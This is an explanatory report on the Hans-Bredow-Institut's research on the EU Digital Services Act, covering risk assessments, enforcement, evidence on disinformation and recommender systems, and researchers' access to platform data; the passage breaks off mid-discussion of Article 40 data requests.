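# The Hans-Bredow-Institut's research on the EU Digital Services Act and systemic risks

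## The Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms and the institute that studies them

The Digital Services Act (DSA), formally Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the European Union's law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that transmit, store or publish what other people put online. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 2022, and it has applied in full since 17 February 2024. All online platforms have some duties under it, such as giving users reasons when they remove a post. The largest services have the heaviest duties and must identify and reduce the harm that their own design and use may do to society. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in Hamburg studies how this part of the law works, and its lawyers advise German lawmakers on enforcement.

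### The yearly cycle

A service comes under the stricter rules when the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates it as a "very large online platform" (VLOP) or "very large online search engine" (VLOSE). The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about 10% of the population, according to the law blog EU Law Analysis (2026). The duties for the two categories are much the same, so this report calls both "very large platforms".

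On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's list held 28 services, of which 25 were platforms and three were search engines. The search engines are Google Search, Bing and, since 31 August 2026, ChatGPT. *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026) describes ChatGPT as the first standalone AI service under the Commission's direct supervision. Providers count their own users, and the method they use can determine whether they are listed. The German fashion retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million monthly users in retail but only 26.8 million for third-party content, and it would not be on the list if only the second figure counted.

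The duties begin four months after designation. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were designated on the same day and have until January 2027 to assess their risks, according to CADE's *EU classifies ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox as very large online services*.

What they have to assess is in Article 34. FRA's *Digital Services Act* (2022), an extract from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives the key wording: providers must "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. The article has no general definition of a systemic risk. It has a list of four groups:

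- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them human dignity, privacy, data protection, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being.

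The Digital Services Act lists both the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression as systemic risks. A platform that deletes aggressively to limit illegal posts may therefore create another risk that it must assess.

Providers weigh each risk by its severity and probability. They repeat the assessment at least once a year, and also before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. In January 2026, the Commission began investigating Grok, the AI tool inside the social network X. According to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, the Commission is examining, among other questions, whether X carried out and submitted a risk assessment before it deployed Grok's functions.

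Once a provider has identified risks, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate them. It might redesign a feature, change its terms, moderate differently or adjust its recommender system, the automated system that selects and ranks what a user sees. The provider largely chooses which measures to take. This makes some sense because the provider knows its service best, but it also has the most to lose from a frank assessment.

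Article 37 requires the provider to hire an independent firm once a year, at its own expense, to audit whether it has met its duties. If the auditor's opinion is anything less than positive, the provider has a month to set out how it will respond to the recommendations. Article 42 requires the provider to publish its risk assessment, its mitigation measures and the audit, without confidential passages, within three months of receiving the audit report. By then the next assessment is due or already under way.

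Companies publish their risk assessments only after an audit, so outsiders read them long after they were written. The Commission designated the first services on 25 April 2023, so their first assessments were due that August, but nineteen services did not publish theirs until late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a short review from Georgetown University in Washington, welcomes the new openness but is otherwise critical. Most assessments dealt with what users post and had little about how the product's design adds to the risk. Snap wrote seven pages on physical and mental well-being without considering its disappearing messages or the feature that recommends adults to minors. TikTok pointed to its tool for limiting screen time. Neither its assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool works, and documents from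 litigation in the United States show that TikTok's own teams expected little of it. The TikTok case is more worrying because audits are meant to catch such omissions.

The Commission can also investigate companies itself. It can demand information, open formal proceedings, issue preliminary findings, accept binding commitments and ultimately fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For example, it designated the shopping platform Temu on 31 May 2024, opened proceedings that October, issued preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined it €200 million on 28 May 2026, almost two years after designation. The Commission lists two other fines so far, €120 million for X in December 2025 and €550 million for the marketplace AliExpress in July 2026.

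### Brussels and the national authorities

Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA. Germany's is an office within the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), under a 2024 German law, the Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz (DDG).

The Commission alone enforces the duties of assessment, mitigation and audit. Very large platforms also share some duties with smaller ones, such as handling users' complaints. The coordinator of the country where the company is established can enforce these shared duties as long as the Commission has not opened its own proceedings. The coordinators alone are responsible for platforms below the threshold.

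Where a company is based therefore matters a good deal. Ireland's coordinator is responsible for 17 of the 28 designated services, the Dutch one for six, and Germany's for one, Zalando. The German coordinator also supervises smaller platforms based in Germany, takes complaints from users there, helps decide which researchers may see non-public platform data under Article 40, and sits on the European Board for Digital Services, where the coordinators and the Commission work together. The German parliament can do very little about how YouTube assesses its risks, but it can decide how Germany's own authority is organised, and HBI's lawyers have advised it on this.

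### The institute in Hamburg

The broadcaster Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk and Universität Hamburg founded the institute in 1950 and named it after Hans Bredow, broadcasting commissioner in the Weimar Republic. According to HBI's *Organisation, Financing and History*, it is an independent, non-profit foundation without endowment capital, so it depends on incoming funds. Since 2019 it has belonged to the Leibniz Association, a group of 96 research institutions that the federal and state governments fund jointly. It also receives grants, donations and outside project funding.

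The trustees who supervise the institute's management include officials from federal and Hamburg ministries, two public broadcasters and the media regulator for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. These bodies have a stake in media policy, but the institute's directors set the research plan. Outside experts also review HBI, like every Leibniz institution, at least once every seven years. After the latest review, the Leibniz Association's senate recommended further funding (Leibniz-Gemeinschaft, *Leibniz-Einrichtungen in München, Mannheim, Bremerhaven, Dortmund und Hamburg evaluiert*, 2024). The senate noted that HBI had successfully expanded from media law and journalism research into social media, and that broadcasters and politicians seek its advice. It also wanted HBI to make its data available to outsiders.

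Four of the institute's lawyers write on the DSA, and two of them also hold posts elsewhere that are easy to confuse with their Hamburg posts. Wolfgang Schulz chairs HBI's board of directors, is a law professor at Universität Hamburg, and has been a director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin since 2012, according to HBI's profile of Schulz. Two Berlin universities and a Berlin research centre founded HIIG in 2011, with the Hamburg institute as "integrated co-operation partner", according to HIIG's *Research Report 2018*. Matthias Kettemann co-heads HBI's research programme on the regulation of online communication, heads a research team at HIIG and holds a chair at the University of Innsbruck, according to HBI's profile of Kettemann. A text by Kettemann may therefore come from any of the three institutions.

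Tobias Mast, the programme's other head, is closer to the German authorities. HBI's profile of Mast lists an appointment in January 2024 as an expert to the Bundestag, the German parliament, on the DDG. The Bundestag elected Mast to the German coordinator's advisory board that July and again in October 2025. The seat brings knowledge that few academics have, but it is also relevant when judging HBI authors' assessments of the coordinator's work. According to HBI's profile of Stephan Dreyer, who has been at the institute since 2002, Dreyer works mainly on protecting children in digital media, also studies the regulation of disinformation, and holds offices in several German self-regulation bodies for youth protection.

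The institute's social scientists study the subject empirically. Jan Rau, a junior researcher in its methods lab, studies the manipulation of public opinion and right-wing movements online, according to Rau's HBI profile. Lisa Merten has led the research group on media use and its societal effects since 2026. According to Merten's HBI profile, Merten's largest current project combines records of the websites people visit with repeated surveys to track how their information and political attitudes change together. Rau, Merten, Kettemann and others wrote a 2025 study of disinformation for the Bundesnetzagentur.

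### The DSA Research Network

Much of the cooperation on the DSA between HBI in Hamburg and HIIG in Berlin takes place within the DSA Research Network. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, funds the project, which began in January 2024 and ends on 31 December 2026. HIIG's *DSA research network* lists three partners: HIIG, HBI and the DSA Observatory, which belongs to the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law. HBI's *DSA Research Network* adds the Network of Centers, a worldwide association of internet research centres. The partners want to collect workable reform proposals before the EU institutions begin their own review, and are working towards 2027, when the Commission is to evaluate the DSA.

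Their sounding board is an invited group called the Circle of Friends. The membership list from the DSA Research Network (2025) has 29 names, mostly from NGOs, think tanks and universities, along with officials from the French, Irish and Dutch regulators and one person from Stiftung Mercator. It includes two industry-backed bodies, but no platform company and nobody from the German coordinator. They therefore hear mostly from people who use or enforce the DSA and little from the companies that have to comply with it, although HIIG counts platforms among the groups that have to work together on the law.

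It has met four times, all online. In November 2024 the members listed topics that needed research, and the DSA Research Network's *Recap of the Kick-Off* (2025) records the list. Access to platform data took up the most space. The members also proposed ethnographic fieldwork on how companies assess their risks, but doubted that the companies would allow researchers to observe them.

In April 2025, the DSA Research Network discussed whether a separate EU agency should take over the Commission's enforcement role. National coordinators must be independent under Article 50, but the Commission is a political body that also enforces the law. The network's *Recap of the 2nd meeting* (2025) gives arguments on both sides. An agency might be more objective, but a transfer could waste expertise and look like a demotion of the DSA. The case for a new agency seems weaker because the Commission's competition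 department has much the same structure and a reputation for objectivity, so structure alone cannot explain a lack of it. Members also said that a platform or its owners may themselves be the risk, which no company is likely to state in its own risk assessment. Some therefore wanted more attention to what companies actually do under Article 35.

By November 2025 the partners had drafted a database of substantive, procedural and organisational reform proposals, but the members were less sure that anyone should propose reforms at all. According to the DSA Research Network's *Recap of the 3rd meeting* (2026), they feared that reopening the law amid American pressure and a deregulatory mood would give its opponents a chance to weaken it, and some preferred improvements that need no new legislation. The case for reforming audits was clearer, since platforms, audit firms and researchers were all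 dissatisfied with them. But the members disagreed on whether an auditor should judge the substance of a company's internal processes or only document them, in which case the TikTok audit may have been adequate.

Participants at the same meeting heard a warning that stakeholders who enter an evaluation unprepared lose influence over it. Five months later, in April 2026, most members were still not actively preparing, according to the DSA Research Network's *Recap of the 4th meeting* (2026). They cited competing priorities and uncertainty about scope and timetable, and there was a perception that the Commission was playing down the evaluation. The partners were planning a two-part blog post on reform proposals and the evaluation, and HBI announced that it would turn to the overlap between the DSA and AI regulation. This is a modest result for a project that set out to be early, and its funding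 ends the day before the evaluation year begins.

### Opinions, studies, articles and interviews

HBI researchers write about the DSA for different readers. In legal opinions, they address lawmakers and argue for changes to a particular draft. Mast's publication list (HBI, 2024) includes a short 2023 opinion on the draft DDG, written with Kettemann, Schulz and Dreyer, and a statement that Mast submitted alone to the Bundestag in February 2024. Each gives the view of the people who signed it. In commissioned studies, such as the one for the Bundesnetzagentur, researchers answer a question the client has chosen.

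Researchers choose their questions more freely in academic articles, such as Mast's (2024) ten-page *Platform Law as EU Law* in the journal *GRUR International*. The largest academic work is a legal commentary, a genre in which German lawyers explain a statute article by article for courts, authorities and practitioners. *Digital Services Act / Digital Markets Act* (2025), edited by Mast, Kettemann, Dreyer and Schulz, covers the DSA and its companion law on competition in digital markets. The Munich publisher C.H. Beck published it in German on 20 March 2025. At 1,600 pages, it is the institute's most extensive publication, according to HBI's *DSA DMA Commentary* (2025).

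The researchers also explain the law in public commentary, and often defend it. Kettemann was on the panel of a press briefing recorded in Science Media Center's *Regulierung sozialer Medien und Tech-Giganten* (2025), and in 2026 he and Schulz wrote a post for HIIG's blog on the charge that the DSA is censorship. The same few lawyers contribute to nearly all these forms of work, so an opinion, a commentary and a blog post that agree may reflect one judgment rather than three independent ones.

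## What counts as a systemic risk, and what the evidence on disinformation shows

Article 34 lists systemic risks without explaining what makes a risk systemic, so companies and anyone who wants to check their work have to decide this for themselves. *Gesellschaftliche Auswirkungen systemischer Risiken* (Watolla, Zerrer et al., 2025) proposed a definition for the Bundesnetzagentur and then reviewed research on one such risk, disinformation in elections and other democratic processes. The paper lists Jan Rau and Lisa Merten under HBI, Ann-Kathrin Watolla and Matthias Kettemann under HIIG, and Patrick Zerrer and Cornelius Puschmann under the University of Bremen.

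### From banks to platforms

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. A bank is systemically important if it is large and other institutions depend heavily on it, because its collapse can destabilise the whole financial system. Systemic risk also arises when many institutions make losses at the same time.

Watolla and colleagues argue that the financial concept of systemic risk does not fit platforms well. The financial system has fairly clear borders, while the "system" around a platform includes governments, parties, newsrooms and other companies. Digital services operate independently of one another, so simultaneous losses at several of them are not realistic.

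They keep the idea of mutual dependence. Before the 2025 German election, for example, X's owner, Elon Musk, publicly supported the far-right party AfD, which gave it more reach on X. Google threatened to stop investing in news organisations through the Google News Initiative. In both cases a party or a newsroom comes to depend on a company's decisions, even though nothing collapses. They also keep the idea of size, because people form their opinions on a service that reaches a tenth of the EU's population. They therefore define systemic risks as dangers that arise from the ties between institutions and actors in public communication, and from the central role of digital services in forming individual and collective opinion.

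This definition suits elections better than online marketplaces. Dangerous toys sold on a marketplace fall under Article 34 as illegal content, but it is hard to see what they have to do with forming opinions. The definition also has no threshold at which an ordinary problem becomes a systemic one. The study comes closer to one later, when it describes disinformation as a systemic risk especially when it reaches many users.

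In *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, Marsh (2024) reported on work by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch with outside researchers and civil society groups, who discussed real cases of possible systemic risk and began a "risk repository". Marsh found many of the challenges "practical rather than conceptual", since researchers were able and willing to contribute cases despite the Act's vague wording. This seems right for researchers, who can document a harmful feature without first deciding what "systemic" means. It is less convincing for enforcement, because the company makes the first assessment and has less to mitigate if it defines the risk narrowly.

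### How the study mapped the research

The 2025 study is a scoping review, which maps the range of research on a question without pooling the results into one estimate. Watolla and colleagues chose this method because the field spans many disciplines, from political science to computer science, and because presumed effects are hard to verify. They mainly selected literature published since 2022, the year the EU adopted the DSA. They prioritized the services most used in Germany and Europe, and studies of systemic risks in German or European public debate. They used older and international work as background.

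Alongside peer-reviewed research, the researchers read "grey" literature, which authorities, NGOs and research institutes publish themselves, as well as the platforms' own threat reports and the risk assessments published in November 2024. Companies can see things on their services that nobody else can, but they have an interest in making their defences look good. The researchers had no access to confidential findings, for instance from intelligence services, and some of the studies they read did not explain their methods fully. Their method chapter does not list the databases, the search terms or the number of works included, so another team could not repeat the selection. When they write that hardly any studies exist on a point, they are relying on their knowledge of the field, and a documented search would have made the claim stronger.

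They also had to define disinformation. Their 2025 paper cites HBI's 2021 opinion on disinformation, by Dreyer and colleagues, which predates the DSA, for the point that no uniform definition exists. The paper uses four features: the information is demonstrably false or misleading, it could harm society, particular actors spread it deliberately, and they do so for political or economic ends. Intent separates it from misinformation, which people pass on without meaning harm. The paper avoids the platforms' definitions because a company can change its own at any time.

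In practice they were less strict and included studies that use only some of the four features. Otherwise they would have had little to review. As a result, a good part of the evidence is about false information in general. Three of the four large cross-country surveys they discuss do not separate deliberate falsehoods from honest mistakes.

### What researchers know about Doppelgänger

The study's most useful idea is to distinguish whether disinformation exists on a platform, whether people see it (exposure), and whether it changes what they think or do (effects). In public debate, people often treat the existence of disinformation as evidence of its effects. The Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger shows how large the gap between the two can be.

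The campaign's existence is beyond reasonable doubt. Since 2022 it has spread pro-Russian narratives through fake media websites, manipulated content and automated accounts. It aims to discredit Western governments, polarise society and weaken support for Ukraine. Meta, Facebook's owner, identified it in 2022 and attributed it to Russian companies under EU sanctions. The German foreign ministry also exposed a large network of accounts posing as European quality media. Attributing a campaign is often much harder. Watolla and colleagues note that methods for detecting automated accounts still misclassify some of them, and that a coordinated campaign can look like a real grassroots movement.

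Much less is known about exposure. Groups like Doppelgänger use fake accounts to like and share posts, including those of real politicians, to make them look more popular than they are. A high number of likes may therefore come from the campaign's own accounts. The reports on the 2024 European elections contain no clear sign that these groups got unusually high engagement from authentic users. Meta rates the risk as low, although outside researchers have found the activity extensive and intense. These findings are compatible because a campaign can post a lot and reach few people. But Meta is partly judging its own defences, and outsiders have little data to check its assessment.

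The researchers found hardly any studies that measure exposure to disinformation and its effect on how people vote. They warn against linking an election result to a disinformation campaign merely because the campaign existed. Nobody has shown whether Doppelgänger changed votes.

Article 34 covers "actual or foreseeable" negative effects, so a company cannot refuse to assess Doppelgänger just because no one has proved that it did any harm. The lack of proof matters more under Article 35, which requires measures to be proportionate and effective, because it is difficult to judge what is proportionate to a harm of unknown size.

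### Why effects are so hard to prove

To prove that disinformation caused a change, researchers would have to show that people saw it before the change, and that it acted directly and alone. Watolla and colleagues apply this last condition to parts of a change as well as the whole, which makes sense because nobody believes that disinformation alone decides elections. This is hard to prove because the economy, the media and political culture all shift at the same time, and a campaign may take months or years to have its full effect. Ordinary population samples also contain too few extremists, who may be the people most affected.

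Surveys are of limited help because people can report only the disinformation they recognise. Experiments are the best method, but exposing people to disinformation to see what happens would be ethically very problematic. The most informative experiments change something on a real platform for tens of thousands of users, and researchers can rarely run them without the platform's cooperation.

Surveys show that people worry about disinformation. In a representative 2023 survey by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, 84% of respondents in Germany called deliberately spread falsehoods online a large or very large problem for society, and 86% suspected that the people spreading them want to manipulate election results. People seem to worry mainly that others will be influenced. In an earlier German survey, which was not representative, very few respondents thought that they could be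 influenced themselves, while more than two thirds believed that "fake news" influenced how the population intended to vote.

Worry about disinformation and perceived exposure to it probably reinforce each other, since anxious people look harder for falsehoods and find more. According to the paper, the perception of disinformation, justified or not, also lowers trust in institutions. If so, a government that exaggerates a disinformation campaign's success may help the campaign by lowering that trust further.

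### Polarisation, trust and deepfakes

The study's conclusions are firmer on the conditions in which disinformation spreads. People tend to notice content that appeals to their group, stirs negative emotion or moralises, and competition for attention rewards those who supply it. According to Watolla and colleagues, this has made public debate more confrontational, which makes it harder for a democracy to act collectively. Several studies find that outrage helps disinformation go viral, and that people share more of it when they follow their first emotional reaction.

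"Polarisation" can mean that parties move apart in ideology, that their supporters come to dislike each other (affective polarisation), that opinions on a single issue such as migration diverge, or that public language becomes more confrontational. The authors do not treat all of this as harmful, because some conflict arises when marginalised groups demand equality and others resist. They reserve "destructive polarisation" for forms that endanger democracy, with signs such as hostile and distrustful debate, unwillingness to compromise, and attacks on the legitimacy of democratic institutions.

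How much of this comes from digital media is unclear. The broadest evidence in the study is Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues' (2023) review of 496 works. Digital media were associated with more political participation and news consumption in autocracies and emerging democracies, but with more populism, polarisation and distrust in established democracies. These correlations do not show which came first, and polarisation in the United States probably began long before social media, with television and radio making it worse.

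The storming of the US Capitol in 2021 illustrates the difficulty. It was closely linked to #StopTheSteal, a disinformation campaign prepared well in advance. But Donald Trump's own campaign and Fox News also claimed that the election had been stolen. Researchers who studied the disinformation campaign rated social media as secondary to political elites and mainstream media. A risk assessment limited to one platform would miss most of this.

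The evidence on trust is similar. People who use social media more tend to trust traditional news less, but researchers cannot say whether one causes the other. People with low trust tend to participate less in parties and elections, but not less in protests and other informal politics.

Watolla and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Birrer and Just (2024), which found that about 40% of participants failed to recognise deepfakes (realistic video or audio made with AI) as manipulated, and that people overestimated their ability to spot them. In a simple choice between real and fake, someone guessing would miss about half of the deepfakes, so a 40% failure rate is only a little better than chance. The failure rate is probably higher today, because the deepfakes studied were made in 2024 or earlier, and the unnatural faces and speech rhythms that gave them away are disappearing.

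People can fail to spot a deepfake and still not believe its message. Studies disagree on whether deepfakes persuade people more than false text does, and the authors found no empirical support for the fear of mass manipulation. They see a stronger case for an indirect harm, in which people who know they have encountered deepfakes become less sure of everything else.

This complicates the remedies. Labels on manipulated content can increase uncertainty and lower trust in media generally, and wrongly labelling a genuine video makes people doubt labels altogether. Corrections by journalists usually reach far fewer people than the original falsehood and sometimes spread it further. The researchers stress media literacy and critical thinking, but warn that AI-generated content is becoming better and more personalised. Improving media literacy has the advantage of not requiring anyone to remove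 content, but it is slow, and a platform can hardly rely on it alone to meet its obligations under Article 35.

### The Board's annual reports

Companies' assessments would be more useful if someone compared them. Article 35 gives this task to the European Board for Digital Services. Each year, the Board and the Commission must report on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025. In *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, Watolla (2026) of HIIG, HBI's partner in the DSA Research Network, found the report disappointing.

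The main complaint is that the Board summarised what companies and civil society groups had published without examining it. In its chapter on risks, the Board went through the four groups of Article 34 in order but did not work out which risks occur most often or where in the EU they occur. It added public figures and crises to the group on elections and civic discourse because "several" providers and organisations had reported such risks, but it did not say which providers and organisations these were. It also listed mitigation measures without judging whether they work.

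Watolla shows what a comparison could have found. Google uses no scale for the severity of a risk, Snapchat uses three levels, Pinterest four, and LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X five. For Facebook, Meta puts child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures, hate speech at tier 4 and infringement of intellectual property at tier 2. After countermeasures, all three are at tier 2. A regulator ought to ask whether Meta's measures are very good against abuse material and achieve nothing measurable against infringement, or whether the scale is too crude to be of much use. X describes many of its risks as extensions of offline ones and warns that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". Watolla reads this as moving responsibility from the company to the people who misuse its service. That reading is fair, and it is a good reason to care about definitions.

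One of Watolla's charges looks mistaken. The Board wrote that it "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised". Watolla takes this to mean that the Board covered only risks that had already materialised and ignored foreseeable ones, but the sentence means nearly the opposite, that the Board left out actual harm. In the second report, which the European Board for Digital Services (2026) adopted on 1 July 2026, the same sentence follows a passage that distinguishes a risk of harm from harm that has occurred. Leaving out actual harm is open to a different objection, because it is hard to tell which risks are most prominent without looking at what has gone wrong.

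The second report addresses some of the other criticisms. It sorts measures by type of service, separating social media from marketplaces, pornographic platforms and search engines, and lists its outside studies in an annex. It also includes risks that companies did not report, if several independent experts corroborate them. But the chapter on risks still follows Article 34, and the European Board for Digital Services says that the choice of examples implies no ranking. The report again does not label any practice "best" or "good", and leaves this to future editions.

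Such caution may be sensible, because the Commission helps to write the report and also investigates the companies in it, and a company could cite praise for a measure in its defence in a later case. But the law asks for best practices, and readers may take the list of measures as a list of best practices anyway. UKE's *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* (2025), an announcement by Poland's telecoms regulator, calls the first report's measures "effective", a judgement the Board had declined to make.

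The journalist Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, also noticed that more than two years after the DSA came into force, regulators still depended on companies to flag problems. Scott read the first report as a political document as well. It repeatedly says that the DSA protects free speech, and it appeared while the US government was comparing the law to censorship.

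### Lawful speech and the charge of censorship

Kettemann and Schulz took up the charge of censorship in their 2026 post for HIIG's blog. The charge has some basis in how the law works. Platforms have to reduce negative effects on civic discourse and elections even when the posts behind them are legal, as false political claims often are. A company that fears a fine and is unsure what the regulator expects may delete lawful posts to be safe, in which case the state would have restricted speech without ordering it.

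Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA do not require a platform to remove any particular lawful post. Excessive deletion itself counts as a risk, as the Board also warned in its first report. Users can appeal against moderation decisions to the company, an out-of-court body or the courts. Providers can also reduce risks without deleting posts, for example by changing how they rank them.

These replies refute the cruder claim that EU officials decide which opinions may appear online, but they do less to answer the worry about indirect pressure. Watolla and colleagues describe the DSA as a "hybrid" structure of steering factors, a term they take from Schulz and Ollig (2023). The law sets the goals and the procedure, while a private company writes the rules for its service and applies them to individual posts. When the company removes a lawful post, the authority can truthfully say that it didn't order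 the removal, and the company can say that it was managing a risk, so a user may find it hard to hold either of them responsible.

Not all critics of this kind oppose regulation. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Rights Risks Forum Event Report* (2026), participants worried that disputed definitions of systemic risk could overshadow human rights, and that treating digital spaces as inherently risky could give governments an excuse to overreach. Like Marsh, they also thought that practical implementation receives too little attention.

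No one has yet shown whether the DSA has led platforms to remove more lawful speech. Platforms file their reasons for moderation decisions in a public database, which helps, but a reason such as "breach of our terms" does not show whether the platform adopted those terms for fear of a fine. Until this is known, the weak evidence on the effects of disinformation is an argument for measures that do not depend on judging opinions. Doppelgänger is a fairly easy case, because a platform can remove cloned news sites and fake accounts for pretending to be someone else, whatever their content. Politicians who spread the same claims under their own names are much harder to deal with. Meta reported that most of the coordinated inauthentic activity it disrupted before the 2024 European elections was domestic.

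## Recommender systems and researchers' access to platform data

A platform that leaves a politician's false claim online still affects how many people see it, because its recommender system determines where the claim appears in each user's feed. Article 27 of the DSA requires all but the smallest online platforms to explain, in their terms and conditions, the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can change them. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version of each system that does not use profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict what someone likes or will do. Under Article 34, they must also assess how their recommender systems contribute to systemic risks.

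In the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities ask platforms to present the recommender options with and without profiling equally and not to nudge users towards profiling. Platforms should also stop collecting data to profile a user while the option without profiling is on. Otherwise people who opt out would see a different feed but still be tracked in the same way.

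These rules help users more than researchers. A description of a main parameter, such as "posts you are likely to interact with", may be accurate, but it does not show how often the system has promoted a false story.

### Echo chambers and constant clashes

Platforms use recommender systems to increase engagement, such as likes, comments and shares. The systems learn from a user's past behaviour, and sometimes from that of the user's friends or family. According to Watolla and colleagues, they mainly favour polarising or viral posts, whether or not these are true. Networks of fake accounts can exploit this by liking a post, which may lead the system to show it to more real users. Dubious material also fills "data voids", which are new or disputed topics on which reliable sources have published little.

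Many people fear that recommender systems trap users in echo chambers. Rau and Stier (2019) split this hypothesis into two claims, that people online separate into like-minded audiences and that this separation polarises society. The 2025 study adopts their analysis.

The evidence for separation is mixed. Politically radical users are often more active online and tend to share what fits their views, so one-sided communities do form. Research also found that YouTube recommended conspiracy videos to people who had already engaged with similar ones. But these communities are rarely their members' only source of information, and someone in a radical Telegram group may still watch the evening news.

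Watolla and colleagues also doubt that separation polarises people. They think the constant clash of political opponents in a shared space is probably one of the strongest polarising factors online. Some political actors deliberately provoke these clashes to create a favourable climate for their agenda. If they are right, a platform that mixes more opposing views into people's feeds to break up echo chambers could increase polarisation.

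Experimental evidence gives this view some support, but it comes largely from the United States. Bail and colleagues (2018), whom the study cites, paid Twitter users to follow an account that shared opposing political views. Republicans became more conservative, while Democrats did not change significantly. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook to reduce the like-minded content that thousands of users saw for three months around the 2020 US election, and found no measurable change in polarisation. This is evidence against a strong echo chamber effect, although three months may be too short to undo habits formed over years.

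Watolla and colleagues conclude that recommender systems can reinforce closed communities, but that the strength of this effect can hardly be determined. Researchers have too little data, and platforms use different algorithms and change them often. A finding about YouTube may therefore not hold for TikTok, or for YouTube a few years later. Users also influence what the system shows them, since someone who clicks on conspiracy videos gets more of them. To separate the user's influence from the system's, a researcher would need to know what the same person would have seen and done under a different ranking.

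### What newer audits add

Nine months later, Steffen, Kroon and Wiewiorra (2025) of WIK, a communications policy institute in Bad Honnef, reached a firmer conclusion. In *Verbreitung und Auswirkungen von Desinformation im Kontext des DSA & Online-Plattformen*, they argue that ranking for engagement systematically favours sensational, emotional and polarising content, often at the expense of accuracy.

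Their most striking evidence is the Bertelsmann Stiftung's audit of TikTok before the 2025 German election. Researchers used accounts they controlled, known as "sock puppets", to imitate undecided users aged 21 to 25. Half of the party-political content that TikTok recommended to these accounts related to the AfD, compared with 15% for the conservative CDU/CSU. The first AfD video appeared after 11 to 12 minutes on average, while content from the Social Democrats (SPD) or the liberal FDP often took more than an hour to appear or never did. The SPD had posted more videos than the AfD, so the number of posts alone cannot explain the gap.

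The audit is good evidence of what TikTok recommended to these accounts, but weaker evidence of why. Steffen and colleagues suggest that the AfD's style, such as its use of fear when discussing migration, suits a system that rewards emotional reactions and viewing time. This is plausible, but content "related to" a party may also come from its supporters or critics, and a count of the party's own videos leaves that content out.

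Steffen and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 30,000 short political videos by the think tank Das Progressive Zentrum. Videos attacking opponents had 40% more reach, videos about migration had 11% more, and videos about the environment had 18% less. They treat these differences as rewards and penalties from the algorithm. But reach also depends on what viewers choose to watch and share, so the figures alone cannot separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's.

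Internal Facebook documents confirm that the company ranked its news feed by predicted engagement and had separate models for posts people were likely to forward. A computer simulation that Steffen and colleagues cite found that ranking by popularity speeds up the spread of disinformation, while ranking by similarity between items could limit it. The feed without profiling that Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer can still rank posts by overall popularity, whereas similarity ranking usually needs a record of what the user has liked. Opting out of profiling may therefore protect users' privacy without reducing the disinformation they see.

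The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both describe ranking that favours polarising posts. Steffen and colleagues mostly ask which content gets visibility, while Watolla and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much the algorithm contributes and how it affects society. The WIK study itself reports that none of the large platforms publishes how much of its users' exposure to disinformation comes from recommendations. It seems reasonable to accept that engagement ranking often favours polarising content, at least on the platforms researchers have audited. The evidence does not support the word "systematically", nor does it show how many people changed their opinions.

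### One question, two routes

Article 40 of the DSA is supposed to give researchers the missing data. Suppose a team in Hamburg wants to know how often Facebook users in Germany saw a particular claim from the Doppelgänger campaign in the month before an election. Surveys are too unreliable for this. The researchers could record participants' browsing with their consent, but most tracking tools cannot record what appears inside social media apps, so the team needs data from Facebook's owner, Meta.

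Researchers studying Meta's platforms would start with public data, for which they apply directly to Meta under Article 40(12) of the DSA. Meta decides whether they meet the conditions. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks in the EU. Both universities and non-profit organisations qualify.

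If Meta agrees, the team can search public posts through a content library or an API, an interface through which software retrieves data. It then has to sort the results, and some automated methods have trouble telling a post that spreads a false claim from one that debunks it. The researchers would then know how many public posts carried the claim and how people reacted. Even with a total view count, they could not tell how many different people in Germany saw the claim or whether Facebook recommended it to them.

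The application itself can be an obstacle. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, a policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025), reports that Snap's form has 8 questions and Meta's has 55, including one about the applicant's date of birth. Some researchers said that platforms rejected them because they lived outside the EU, although Article 40 has no such condition. Others had to narrow their projects repeatedly.

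To answer the rest of the question, the team would need non-public data under Article 40(4), which can include records of what individual users saw and which posts the system recommended to them. The researchers must belong to a research organisation and commit to publishing their results free of charge. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, they must first consider whether public data would be enough.

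Next, researchers have to work out what to request. Platforms should publish catalogues of their data, including data on the risks they have identified. The catalogues need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data that is not in them. But platforms expect requests to be specific, which is hard when researchers do not know that a dataset exists.

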